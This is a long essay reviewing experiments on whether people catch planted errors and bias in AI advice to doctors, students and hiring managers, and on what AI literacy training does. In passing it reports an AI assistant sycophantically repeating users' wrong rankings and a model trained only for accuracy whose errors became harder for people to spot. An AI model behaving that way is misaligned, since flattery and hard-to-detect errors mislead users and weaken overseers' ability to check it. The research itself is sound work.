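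A test that allows tools should also record which ones people use, because people who ask the same model again and people who check another source would both say that they verify AI output. In *AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective* (2026), 30% of the students' comments about verifying answers described going back to the same model, for instance by repeating the question or asking how confident it was. The other 70% described checking another source.

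### Warnings and subject knowledge

Telling people that "some of these answers are wrong" makes a test easier because it prompts them to be skeptical. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) distinguishes being skeptical of an answer, trying to verify it, succeeding, and changing one's reliance on it as a result. It reports that nearly all studies measure reliance and few measure the earlier steps. A test that begins with a warning mostly measures whether people can verify an answer once they have decided to. To find out whether they would decide to, an employer has to plant errors in ordinary work without saying where. It could tell staff in advance that this will happen at some point in the year, and it would need a reliable way to remove any missed errors before they reached a client.

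Ben may also have done well because he knew the subject. Berger and colleagues found that people's accuracy without AI strongly predicted their accuracy with it. Whether this matters depends on the purpose of the test. A client doesn't care whether a lawyer caught an invented case by looking it up or by knowing the case law. But if the test is meant to evaluate a two-hour AI course, the lawyer's years of practice will raise the score and may make the course seem more effective than it was.

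One remedy is to use questions that few people can answer from memory. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) used questions that were hard for the participants and likely to draw fabricated answers from the model. A comparison group answered without AI. A test for lawyers might use recent decisions from a distant jurisdiction and include a few questions without an AI answer to show what each lawyer already knew.

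### How test items age

People learn to recognize the errors they have seen, and those errors change. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe, 2025) surveyed 192 people, mostly in Germany and Switzerland. Of those who said they had seen hallucinations, 58% described poor content quality as the main sign. That sign will become less useful as models write better.

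Some direct evidence suggests that a model's remaining errors can become harder to catch as it improves. In *More Powerful, Less Verifiable?*, Pang, Ye and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to interpret images, rewarding it only for accuracy, and its score on their benchmark rose from 61% to 77%. Ten people then judged faulty descriptions the model had written before and after the training. They caught 70% of the earlier ones and 60% of the later ones. The model also made fewer errors after training, so fewer may have slipped through in total. When the researchers added a larger penalty for errors that people find hard to spot, the share caught rose to 77%. The study used only one small model and ten raters, but it suggests that errors don't have to become harder to spot as accuracy improves.

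A catch rate therefore depends on the errors in the test as well as the person checking them. If Ben caught seven of ten errors from 2024 and five of ten from 2026, he may be as good a checker as ever. Keeping some old items in each new edition of the test would help to distinguish a change in Ben's skill from a change in the errors, at least until the old items leaked. Pang and colleagues also offer a simple way to grade new items by counting how many of five people catch each error within 20 seconds.

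Finding new errors takes work. In Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026), *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, 599 people rated answers from GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro without search results and scored the wrong ones about 0.8 points lower on a five-point scale. The researchers had instructed the models to write those wrong answers, as they had in the search experiment. This allows a clean comparison between a right and a wrong answer to the same question, but these errors may differ from the ones that models make by themselves. To collect natural errors, experts must go through a great deal of correct output. They must also check the correct items carefully, because if one contains a hidden error, the best checkers will find it and be scored as raising a false alarm.

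Testing people's oversight of AI agents requires a different kind of test item, because agents carry out tasks in many steps and the fault may lie in an assumption made halfway through. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) found that people reviewing agents' work missed small errors with large consequences. A new display of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped reviewers find errors faster and made them more confident, but did not meaningfully change their accuracy.

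## Experiments that put errors into AI answers

Errors in AI advice misled doctors in Pakistan even after 20 hours of AI literacy training. Ihsan Ayyub Qazi, a computer scientist at Lahore University of Management Sciences (LUMS), and colleagues ran the trial in the summer of 2025 and published it in 2026. All 44 doctors had taken a course on large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The course covered what these models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output, according to *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. By comparison, a Texas employee can meet a year's training requirement with a one-hour course. The trial's entry rules, listed in FindATrial's *Measuring automation bias in doctors using AI for diagnosis*, also required hands-on practice.

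Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictitious patients from written descriptions. They could use ordinary reference sources and optional recommendations from ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-4o. A computer randomly assigned the doctors to two groups of 22. One group's recommendations contained deliberate, clinically significant errors in three of the six cases, while the other group's had no planted errors. About 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's summary of the trial.

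*Trust or Verify* (AEA RCT Registry, 2025) set out the trial's scoring in advance. Doctors earned points for naming plausible diagnoses, listing the findings for and against each one, choosing the most likely, and proposing next steps. Three reviewers scored the answers without knowing which group a doctor was in. Doctors who received error-free advice averaged 84.9%, and those whose advice contained planted errors averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points, above the 8 that the researchers had designed the trial to detect.

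The errors also made the doctors' final choice of diagnosis less accurate. The group with error-free advice chose correctly in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% in the other group. The second figure includes three cases with sound advice. If the doctors did as well on those as the error-free group, they chose the right diagnosis in about 62% of the cases with planted errors. The 62% doesn't measure how often doctors caught the errors, because some of them never opened the faulty recommendation.

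### What the trial shows about training

Because every doctor had taken the course, the trial measured the effect of the errors but not of the training. The 20 hours did not fully protect these doctors, but the results are compatible with the course having helped, done nothing or done harm. If untrained doctors would have lost 28 points to the same errors, the course halved the damage. If they would have lost 14, it made no difference, and if they would have lost only 10, it made matters worse, perhaps by making doctors too confident in their ability to handle the tool.

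To distinguish between these possibilities, a trial would need four groups: trained and untrained doctors, each with and without planted errors. The effect of training would be the difference between how much the errors reduced performance in trained doctors and in untrained doctors. The trial would need many more than 44 doctors, because a difference between two differences is harder to estimate than either one.

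The trial also differed from work in a clinic. Half the advice in the affected group was faulty, a much higher share than doctors would normally see, and people become less willing to report faults when faults are rare. On the other hand, a doctor with a real patient has more at stake than a score, and can ask questions and order tests.

Medical experience also seems to give incomplete protection. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the system's credibility, but 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

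| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups were almost equally accurate when the suggestions were right, so an evaluation that used only sound advice would have missed most of the benefit of experience. Even the most experienced radiologists got fewer than half of the cases with misleading suggestions right. Years of reading mammograms provide far more training than any AI course, so a short general course is unlikely to remove the problem in work like this.

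### Automation bias or ordinary bad advice

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu argued in a reply to Qazi's trial that wrong information from colleagues also misleads doctors, and that the goal should be calibrated trust. Doctors with calibrated trust rely on advice when it is likely to be right and doubt it when it is likely to be wrong.

Their point about colleagues is a reason to doubt that automation bias explains the result. Qazi and colleagues compared good and bad advice from the same machine, but they did not give any doctors the same bad advice under a colleague's name. The trial therefore cannot show that doctors followed the bad advice because it came from a machine. A further experiment could settle this by attributing identical recommendations to ChatGPT for some doctors and to a senior colleague for others. If both groups lost 14 points, general deference to plausible advice would explain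 the result, and lessons on how language models work would address the wrong weakness. Doctors might benefit more from practice in forming their own diagnosis before they read anyone else's.

A doctor who adopts a wrong diagnosis does the patient the same harm whether it came from a chatbot or a colleague. The comparison with colleagues is also less reassuring than it sounds, because doctors usually learn which colleagues to trust on which subjects, and a popular AI system can give thousands of doctors the same wrong answer.

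A companion trial by Qazi's team strongly supports calibrated trust. In *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, 58 doctors trained to use LLMs worked through up to six cases. Those given GPT-4o and conventional resources averaged 71.4%, compared with 42.6% for those given conventional resources alone, an adjusted difference of 27.5 points. Both groups took about the same time per case. A doctor who refused all AI advice for fear of errors would have missed that gain.

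The doctors could have gained more, because the model alone outscored the doctors who used it by 11.5 points. They must have ignored some good advice or failed to ask for it, which is under-reliance. Copying the model every time would also have been a mistake, because doctors outperformed it in 31% of cases, according to LUMS. Qazi said these cases involved warning signs and contextual details that the model seemed to have missed. Doctors would have done best by deferring to the model in most cases and overruling it in the rest, if they could tell when it was wrong.

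It is unclear how much of the large gain came from the 20-hour course. In an earlier trial by Goh and colleagues (2024), which *Augmentation or erosion* also covers, access to GPT-4 raised doctors' scores by only about 2 points, a difference that was not statistically significant. But the two trials used different doctors, models and cases, and neither assigned training at random. The doctors in Pakistan also had a lot of room to improve on 42.6%.

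How far people should trust AI advice depends partly on how much it helps when it is right, which is sometimes very little. Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, randomly assigned 111 medical students to receive correct AI explanations, misleading ones or none. Ong, Sui and colleagues (2026), in *Reconciling how clinical reasoning is learned in the age of artificial intelligence*, note that the test had 25 multiple-choice questions about clinical cases and that the students had not yet begun clinical training. Misleading explanations lowered accuracy compared with no explanation, and correct ones did not significantly raise it. Students given misleading explanations also tended to be confident whether their answers were right or wrong, so they had little reason to ask for help.

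Using the explanations brought a risk and no clear benefit for students like these, but a large benefit for the doctors in the companion trial. A training program therefore has to teach people to vary their trust with the evidence, rather than aim for a fixed amount of skepticism. Qazi's planted-error trial can't show how well the doctors did this, because its main result averages all six cases without separating sound advice from faulty advice.

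### Warnings attached to particular answers

Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) next tried to help trained doctors as they read the advice. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, they gave 72 doctors six cases with optional recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three recommendations contained deliberate errors, and this time both groups saw them. When doctors in one group opened a recommendation, they also saw two cues: ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical datasets, and a numerical rating of that recommendation with a colored light like a traffic signal.

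Three language models from different families supplied the ratings. According to the registry record, which the website Syfrah (2026) reproduces, the light was red if the models' average confidence was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it was at least that high but below 100%, and green only if it was 100%. Green lights still carried a caution, to discourage doctors from relaxing completely.

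Doctors who saw the cues scored 7.6 points higher than those who did not, with a 95% interval of 1.4 to 13.9 points, which is wide enough to include both a trivial benefit and a very large one. This gain can't be compared directly with the 14-point loss in the earlier trial, because the trials used different versions of ChatGPT and weighted the answers differently. The second trial's scoring plan gave 18 points for the most accurate final diagnosis and one for each plausible alternative, while the earlier plan gave only two points for the best final diagnosis.

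A red light marks a recommendation as doubtful before the doctor has read it, so a doctor could improve just by following the light. Hospitals may have an excellent reason to install such lights, since patients benefit whoever finds the error, but the improvement is weaker evidence of AI literacy. The researchers did not test the doctors afterward with the lights off, so we don't know whether they had become better at judging recommendations themselves.

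The lights may also work better on planted errors than on natural ones. When a researcher alters a recommendation, three independent models have a good chance of disagreeing with the altered version. But models trained on similar material may make the same natural mistake, and the light could turn green beside a wrong answer. A trial with naturally occurring errors would test this. Testing the cues separately would also help, because doctors who saw the traffic light always saw the accuracy figure too. If the figure alone produced the gain, hospitals could display it at almost no cost.

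### Reading about errors and practicing with them

AI courses often explain that chatbots make mistakes and show a few examples. Puppart and Aru (2025), in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, tested a very short version of such a lesson on 36 Estonian students in their last year of high school. They randomly assigned 19 students to read a text on how ChatGPT works, its limitations and how to use it sensibly, with screenshots of hallucinations. The other 17 read only a general introduction. Students spent an average of 4.3 minutes on the full text and 0.9 minutes on the introduction.

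The students then immediately did eight math puzzles. Each came with a real answer from ChatGPT, including its reasoning, and four of the answers were wrong. Students first decided whether to use the answer. If they declined, they chose from four other options.

| | Read the full text | Read the introduction only |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers adopted (over-reliance) | 48.7% | 55.9% |
| Correct answers rejected (under-reliance) | 36.8% | 19.1% |
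| All ChatGPT answers judged correctly | 57% | 63% |

Across both groups, students adopted 52.1% of the wrong answers. Those who read the full text adopted slightly fewer, but the difference was not statistically significant. But they rejected significantly more correct answers, almost twice as many as the other group. Calculated from the group averages, d′ was about 0.4 for students who read the full text and 0.7 for the others, so the text seems to have made students more suspicious without making them better at telling correct answers from wrong ones.

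With so few students, the study can't rule out a useful effect. The 95% interval for the change in over-reliance runs from about 27 points lower to 13 points higher. Still, Puppart and Aru dropped five students who had read the text in under 30 seconds, which favored the text by leaving the more diligent readers in that group.

By the study's puzzle-by-puzzle counts, students rejected wrong answers 69 times but then found the right one only 22 times, or 32%. Picking at random from the four options would have produced 25%. The researchers had chosen puzzles for seventh and eighth graders, so the students should have been able to do the mathematics. Catching an error and correcting it are separate abilities, and a test that records only whether people flag errors measures the first. That may be enough for an invented legal citation, which a lawyer can delete, but a doctor who rejects a wrong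 diagnosis still has to find the right one.

Students who took longer over an answer were more likely to reject it, whether it was correct or wrong, so the fact that slower students adopted fewer wrong answers may not support telling people to slow down. Reading the text did not make students slower; both groups took about 1.6 minutes to decide on each answer.

Other short lessons have had better results. Puppart and Aru cite two examples. In Morrill and Noetel (2023), a five-minute text reduced both over-reliance and under-reliance. In Chiang and Yin (2021), a short text reduced over-reliance by warning that an AI system performs worse on unfamiliar data. Puppart and Aru suggest that people may respond differently to the simulated AI systems in these earlier experiments than to ChatGPT, which gives a fluent argument for each answer. The content of the lesson may also matter, because people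 can learn when to be suspicious from a warning about unfamiliar data but not from a general account of hallucinations.

#### A workshop with practice

A two-hour workshop in France gave students practice and produced clearer changes in behavior. Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues taught middle-school students, mostly aged 13 to 15, how language models produce text and why they make mistakes (*Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, 2026). The students discussed common problems in AI responses as a class. Small groups then received a goal and a draft prompt, predicted whether the prompt would work, tried it, judged the response, and revised the prompt or asked a follow-up question. None of the exercises resembled the science problems in the later test.

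Two days after the workshop, the students solved six science problems with a chatbot. Each problem came with a suggested prompt. Three of the prompts were well written, and three left out important information and tended to produce vague or incomplete answers. Nobody told the students about the difference. A control group took the same test without a workshop.

| | Workshop | No workshop |
|---|---|---|
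| Accepted an incomplete prompt | 51.5% | 66.7% |
| Accepted a well-written prompt | 74.4% | 79.2% |
| Asked a further question after accepting an incomplete prompt | 59.2% | 27.9% |
| Average final score out of 20 | 11.4 | 10.3 |

The workshop students were also better at judging whether the chatbot's responses were correct. The largest difference was that, after using an incomplete prompt, they asked further questions roughly twice as often as the other students. They were better on average at telling the two kinds of prompt apart (d′ of 0.53 against 0.28), but that difference was not statistically significant. Clerc and colleagues suggest that the workshop mainly helped students act on their doubts. If so, a quiz about AI would not measure this effect, because it does not test whether students act on the problems they notice.

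The study is weak evidence that the workshop caused these differences. The researchers assigned whole classes according to the school timetable, so one group may have had stronger science students or a better teacher. Their main analyses accounted for repeated answers from the same student but not for students sharing a class, which probably makes the results look more certain than they are. Of the 162 students who began, 116 remained in the analysis. The researchers excluded 19 who did not finish all six problems and 27 who attended the workshop but missed the test. If those 27 were less engaged than their classmates, their absence would have raised the workshop group's results.

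The test also did not measure whether students could catch fabricated output. The poor responses came from poor prompts, and a student could improve them by supplying what was missing. Clerc and colleagues explicitly left out checking facts against outside sources. A student could do well on their measures and still accept an invented citation in the answer to a clear question.

#### Errors that users bring with them

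Some errors in AI answers come from the user. Language models tend to agree with their users, which is known as sycophancy. In *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy* (2026), 60 people ranked items by their usefulness for survival, first alone and then with an AI assistant. People with worse initial rankings received worse advice, because the assistant tended to repeat their mistakes. The participants did this before and after training in prompting, which was either general or focused on sycophancy. The training made the assistant copy wrong rankings less and give better advice, but it still repeated some of the users' errors.

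Like the French workshop, this training aimed to get better answers from the system, which leave fewer errors to catch. Employers have good reason to want that, but a catch rate doesn't measure it. An employee who writes careful prompts and so encounters three errors a month may have the same catch rate as a careless colleague who encounters 30, but will pass on far fewer errors.

In a medical school exercise, students could tell that AI had changed their minds but not whether the change had made their diagnoses more accurate. Hayden, Blanco and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, gave 185 second-year students a lecture on what AI can and cannot do, followed by a diagnostic case. The students ranked the possible diagnoses, consulted a chatbot and ranked them again. Accuracy improved for 65 students, with the weakest gaining most, and worsened for 26. Both groups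 rated the AI as more influential than did the students whose accuracy stayed the same.

This was a pilot with no control group, so it can't show what the lecture contributed. The researchers also didn't describe planting errors, so the 26 students may have gone wrong because the chatbot gave bad advice or because they misread good advice. Hayden and colleagues recommend discussing such cases with a teacher afterward, which seems sensible because students who can't recognize a harmful change on their own need someone to point it out.

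### Telling people to be skeptical

Telling people to distrust AI is the cheapest form of training, and it can backfire. In *Interacting with fallible AI*, Peters and Scharlau (2025) ran experiments with 61 people in a laboratory and 70 online. Some participants judged whether pictures of faces and everyday objects were real photographs or AI-generated. Others sorted geometric shapes into two categories. Everyone did the task alone first, then again in a second session with advice they thought came from an AI system. The researchers had made up the advice and lowered its quality for part of the session.

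Before the second session, participants in half the conditions received neutral instructions, while the rest were told to stay skeptical and review every piece of advice. The instruction to be skeptical did not improve performance and tended to make it worse. In a summary from TRR 318, the research center behind the project, Peters said the instruction "had hardly any impact on the use of advice given by AI."

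Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, had more success. Their participants played doctors diagnosing an imaginary disease from pictures of tissue samples. A sample was positive or negative depending on whether it had more dark or light cells. The AI's mistakes were all in the same direction, so the study also tested planted bias. In the first of three experiments, with 175 university students, some participants were told that the AI was wrong 20% of the time and others that it was right 80% of the time. These statements are equivalent, but participants who were told about the errors followed fewer wrong suggestions.

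A general warning that AI can be wrong or biased also helped in the next experiment. The last experiment added a group that worked without AI. People who received the warning still made more errors than that group, so the warning reduced the harm from bad advice but didn't eliminate it.

The difficulty of the tasks may explain why these studies disagree. Anyone can compare the number of dark and light cells, so people who check because of a warning will usually find the mistake. Telling a real face from a good artificial one is much harder, and even skeptical people who look carefully may not know. A warning can make people willing to check, but it can't give them a way to do it. If this is right, a warning about invented citations should help a lawyer who has a legal database and knows how to use it, and do little for someone who has neither the database nor the skill. Nobody has tested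 this explanation directly, and the two studies also differed in the wording of their messages and in how the AI's errors were distributed.

Warnings may also do little for people who are already wary. *Awareness, attitudes, and utilization of large language models among healthcare students* describes a randomized trial by Kıyak and colleagues in which standard warnings about AI's fallibility made no meaningful difference to medical students' diagnoses. The advice was labeled as ChatGPT's, and the students already gave it less weight than people in such experiments usually give advice. If most employees have already heard that chatbots make things up, a compulsory course that repeats the message may change very little.

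The traffic light in Qazi's second trial had an advantage over all these warnings because it gave information about the specific answer on the screen. A general warning applies equally to sound and faulty answers, so by itself it doesn't help people tell them apart. Practice could in principle help them do so without a permanent light, by teaching them where errors tend to occur and how to check for them. The French workshop is encouraging on this point, but no study here directly compares practice, explanation and warning cues on the same task.

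### Does longer training work better?

None of these experiments, and no other known trial, varied the length of AI training while keeping its content the same. The closest is the sycophancy experiment, but it compared two kinds of training, so the content differed. This is a basic gap for rules that count hours, because there is no direct evidence here that a second hour of AI training adds anything to the first.

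| Study | Length of training or message | Practice | Delay before the test | Main outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qazi and colleagues, planted errors | 20 hours for everyone | Yes | No fixed interval | Planted errors lowered scores by 14 points |
| Qazi and colleagues, access to GPT-4o | 20 hours for everyone | Yes | No fixed interval | Access to the model raised scores by 27.5 points |
| Qazi and colleagues, warning cues | At least 10 hours for everyone, plus cues for one group | Yes | None for the cues | Cues raised scores by 7.6 points |
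| Clerc and colleagues | 2 hours | Yes | 2 days | More further questions and better judgments of responses |
| Puppart and Aru | About 4 minutes | No | None | No significant drop in over-reliance; more rejection of correct answers |
| Hayden and colleagues | One lecture | One case, which was also the test | None after the practice | 65 students improved and 26 got worse |
| Peters and Scharlau | An instruction | No | None | No improvement; performance tended to worsen |
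| Vicente and Matute | A short message | No | None | Fewer wrong suggestions followed |

The table does not isolate the effect of training length. The two-hour workshop had a more visible benefit than the four-minute text, but it also included practice, dealt with a different kind of fault and lacked random assignment. The 20-hour course was the longest, but none of the trials that used it had an untrained group for comparison. An administrator therefore could not soundly cite the French study in favor of two hours or the Pakistani one against 20.

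Another problem is that only Clerc and colleagues set an interval between the training and the test, and it was two days. The yearly rule in Texas and the two-year rule in New Jersey would not show whether an effect lasted a week or a decade.

Researchers could test whether longer training helps by teaching one set of lessons on checking AI output in either one hour or four, with the same explanations and examples. If the four-hour group spent the extra time on more practice cases, the trial would measure the value of practice as well as time, so a third group could spend those three hours reviewing the original material. Everyone would judge the same mixture of sound and faulty answers a few days after the lessons and again after six months. Including an untrained group would show whether even the one-hour version worked.

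A trial would need many more participants than most of these studies had. Over-reliance varied widely among the students in Puppart and Aru's experiment, with a standard deviation of about 29 points. With that much variation, a trial would need about 130 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point difference, or somewhat fewer if each person saw more than four faulty answers. Texas already has far more employees than that taking certified courses of different lengths each year, and could randomly assign some of them to short and long versions of the same course.

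## Experiments that put bias into AI recommendations

A biased recommendation can look sound on its own. Suppose a screening tool recommends a well-qualified applicant named Todd Miller for an interview but would have rejected the same application from Jamal Washington. Every statement in the recommendation may be true, and nothing on the recruiter's screen reveals the bias.

People who work with a biased tool can notice the bias, resist it in their own decisions, and report it, but doing one doesn't guarantee the others. A recruiter may notice that a tool favors men and still follow it when two candidates seem equal. Another may resist the bias without noticing it, by choosing before looking at the recommendation. Reporting matters more for bias than for invented facts, because a recruiter who quietly overrules a biased tool protects only the applicants she reviews, while a lawyer who deletes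 an invented citation has fixed the brief.

### The same application under two names

The standard way to expose this kind of bias is to compare responses to résumés that differ only in the name, a method that predates AI screening. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) recounts that when Bertrand and Mullainathan did this with employers in 2004, résumés with White-sounding names received 50% more callbacks than those with Black-sounding names. Researchers now test AI models in a similar way. According to *BiasLab* (2026), Wilson and Caliskan found that the models they tested for résumé screening favored White-associated names in 85% of cases.

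In a small test, a reviewer might run one old application through the tool twice, once under the name Todd Miller and once under the name Jamal Washington, and find that the tool recommends only Todd. Even if repeated runs confirmed the difference, it wouldn't establish a pattern, because the tool might be reacting to something peculiar about one of the two names.

The reviewer therefore takes 20 different applications and submits each under two names, drawing on several names for each group.

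| Result for the pair | Number of pairs |
|---|---|
| Tool recommends both versions | 6 |
| Tool rejects both versions | 4 |
| Tool recommends only the White-sounding name | 9 |
| Tool recommends only the Black-sounding name | 1 |

The tool recommended 15 of the 20 applications under White-sounding names and 7 of the same 20 under Black-sounding names. To judge whether this could be luck, the reviewer looks at the ten applications whose two results differed. Nine were recommended only under the White-sounding name and one only under the Black-sounding name. If the names had no effect, a split at least this lopsided, in either direction, would occur only about 2% of the time.

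A smaller test would have left much more doubt. A single split pair always favors one side, so it can't show a pattern. Five splits in the same direction would still happen by luck about 6% of the time. If seven of ten splits favored White-sounding names, the figure would be 34%, but if 28 of 40 did, the same proportion, it would be less than 2%. The reviewer should also choose the number of pairs in advance, because someone who keeps testing until the results look bad will eventually conclude that a fair tool is biased.

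A difference in results shows that the names changed this tool's recommendations for these applications, but names can suggest class or age as well as race. The tool may still be biased if the test finds no difference, since it may respond to an address or a club membership instead. The test also requires access to the tool and permission to submit fictitious applicants, which many recruiters won't have.

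### Whether people notice the pattern

Most people in the available experiments did not notice bias, even when the researchers made it extreme. In *When Bias Backfires*, Kuhl and Bush (2025) asked participants to act as hiring managers and choose between candidates in three stages of 20 pairs each, first alone, then with recommendations from a supposed AI assistant, and then alone again. In the second stage, 14 pairs consisted of a man and a woman, and the assistant favored the same gender all 14 times. An assistant choosing at random would do that about once in 8,000 attempts.

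Only 8 of the 294 participants in the analysis mentioned any systematic bias. Another 51 tried to work out how the assistant chose, and suggested, for example, that it gave extra weight to education or favored the candidate on the left.

The figure of eight probably understates how many people noticed the bias. Kuhl and Bush asked an optional, open question about whether participants had noticed anything about the tool, and some may have seen the bias without writing it down. Asking directly would have identified more of them, but it would also have prompted people to suspect bias. A fair test would also ask a second group, whose assistant was unbiased, the direct question to see how many people reported bias that wasn't there.

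The bias was even easier to see in experiments by Chen, Jang and Sundar, who showed people examples of the data behind an AI system for recognizing emotions in faces. In one version, all the happy faces were White and all the unhappy faces were Black. In another, every face was White. Penn State's *Most users cannot identify AI bias, even in training data* reports that the three experiments asked 769 people whether the system treated every racial group equally, and most noticed no bias. They became more likely to perceive it when they saw the system misread Black people's expressions and do well with White people's.

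In the third experiment of *Racial Bias in AI Training Data* (2025), which had equal numbers of Black and White participants, Black participants were more likely to identify the bias. According to the abstract, they saw more bias when Black faces made up all the unhappy examples. An organization that relies on its staff to notice bias may therefore miss it if no one from the affected group is checking.

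Participants who didn't call the system unfair may still have noticed the faces. To call it unfair, they had to see that race and emotion went together and know that a system trained on such data would probably learn the connection. A short lesson could teach the second point, which is a fact about how AI works. Asking people to describe the pictures before judging the system would show which step they had missed.

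### Whether people resist

In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) measured how much biased recommendations changed hiring choices. The participants, 528 adults in the United States, read a job description and five résumés and had four minutes to choose three people to interview. Two candidates were White, and another two were both Black, both Asian or both Hispanic, depending on the participant's experimental group. These four were about equally qualified. The fifth was plainly unqualified, so a participant who paid attention had to choose two people from one racial group and one from the other. The researchers discarded any trial in which a participant chose the fifth candidate.

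Each participant did this four times, first without AI and then with neutral, moderately biased and severely biased recommendations in random order. The researchers based the moderate bias on tests of real AI models. In the severe condition, the AI recommended both candidates from one group and neither from the other. For some participants the bias matched common stereotypes, such as favoring White candidates for well-paid jobs, and for others it reversed them. The results for high-status jobs were as follows.

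| AI recommendations | How often the AI favored White candidates | How often people chose more White candidates |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% |
| Moderately biased toward White candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Severely biased toward White candidates | 100% | 90% |
| Moderately biased against White candidates | 26% | 25% |
| Severely biased against White candidates | 0% | 9% |

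People matched the AI's moderate bias almost exactly and departed only slightly from its severe bias. For low-status jobs, they also followed severe bias closely, choosing White candidates 85% of the time when the AI recommended only White candidates and 14% of the time when it recommended none. *Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction*, a study of gender stereotypes, likewise found that a simulated AI could shift people's choices in either direction.

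The design made it easy to defer to the AI. Participants had four similar candidates and an odd number of places, so they needed a tie-breaker, and they could use the AI's recommendation as one. The experiment does not show that people would pass over a clearly better candidate to follow a biased tool. But many real shortlists also require choosing between similar candidates, and a tool that settles every such choice in favor of one group can do a great deal of harm.

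It is harder to tell how many participants noticed the bias. The University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) takes the 90% figure as a sign that people may recognize severe bias but not strongly enough to cancel it. The researchers' article for Brookings, *AI's threat to individual autonomy in hiring decisions*, goes further, concluding that people "cannot adequately identify and mitigate" AI bias. The experiment is good evidence about mitigation but much weaker evidence about identification, because the survey asked about the quality and importance of the recommendations, not whether they had favored a racial group, and each participant saw only one severely biased set.

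Even people who rated the recommendations as poor were about 45 percentage points less likely to choose mostly White candidates for high-status jobs when the AI was severely biased against them than when there was no AI. People who said the recommendations were unimportant largely resisted severe bias that matched stereotypes, shifting their choices by an average of 4 points, but they shifted by 49 points when the bias contradicted stereotypes. This analysis was exploratory and needs repeating. If the finding holds up, a course that illustrates AI bias only with familiar stereotypes may leave people unprepared for other kinds.

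#### When people know about the bias

Warning professionals about an AI's bias made little difference in a European experiment. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs, for a job or a loan, using a fair AI, a discriminatory AI or no AI. The researchers told those with the discriminatory AI beforehand that it took gender and nationality into account and that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. The screen also showed the points it gave for being male or German.

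These professionals followed the discriminatory AI as much as others followed the fair one. Without AI, participants tended to favor women. With the fair AI they showed no preference, and with the discriminatory AI they tended to favor men.

Even when either AI rated one applicant well above the other, participants chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. They had a financial reason to follow the AI, since the researchers paid them according to how a chosen applicant had performed, and most would have earned more by following either AI every time. Real recruiters' incentives can also conflict with avoiding bias if their employer rewards quick or profitable decisions, and training them to recognize bias would not remove that conflict.

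Explaining each recommendation is another way to expose bias, but it had worked poorly in an earlier medical experiment. Jabbour and colleagues (2023) asked 457 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants to diagnose patients with acute respiratory failure. Some of the AI predictions they saw were systematically biased. Half of the clinicians also saw a heatmap, which the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes as a picture of the parts of the chest X-ray the model was using.

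The clinicians were right 73% of the time without AI. Biased predictions lowered their accuracy by 11.3 percentage points without heatmaps and 9.1 points with them, a difference that could be due to chance. According to the University of Michigan, the heatmaps highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. To benefit from a heatmap, a clinician had to realize that the highlighted feature was irrelevant, discard the prediction, and then make the right diagnosis.

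Forming an opinion before seeing the AI's answer may offer more protection. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, people judged whether a set of faces was more happy or more sad before they saw a biased AI's answer. When the AI disagreed, they changed their answer 33% of the time. They deferred to the AI far less than the participants in Wilson and colleagues' study, but judging faces is a different task from choosing job candidates, so the order may not be the reason. A hiring experiment that randomly varied the order would show whether it matters.

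### After the AI is gone

Biased advice can affect decisions that people later make alone. In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, Vicente and Matute (2023) had people classify simulated medical samples with help from an AI that made systematic errors. When the participants then worked without the AI, they made the same errors.

Their 2026 experiments on warnings, described in the previous section, also included a stage without AI. In the last experiment, the AI always mislabeled samples with 60% dark cells and 40% light cells. The table shows how often people got those samples wrong.

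| Group | First stage | Second stage, with no AI for anyone |
|---|---|---|
| AI advice, with a warning | 32% | 15% |
| AI advice, without a warning | 35% | 24% |
| No AI advice in either stage | 4% | 6% |

The warning barely helped while the AI was giving advice, although similar warnings had reduced errors in the earlier experiments. Vicente and Matute see a benefit in the second stage, where only the unwarned group did significantly worse than people who had never received advice. However, the warned and unwarned groups did not differ significantly from each other, which weakens the evidence for that benefit.

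More than 80% of the people in each AI group said they had detected errors, and on average they estimated the AI's error rate at about 20%, close to the true 17%. But the researchers did not ask which samples the AI got wrong, so we can't tell from these answers whether participants noticed the bias. Someone can know that a tool is wrong one time in six without realizing that it is always wrong about the same kind of case.

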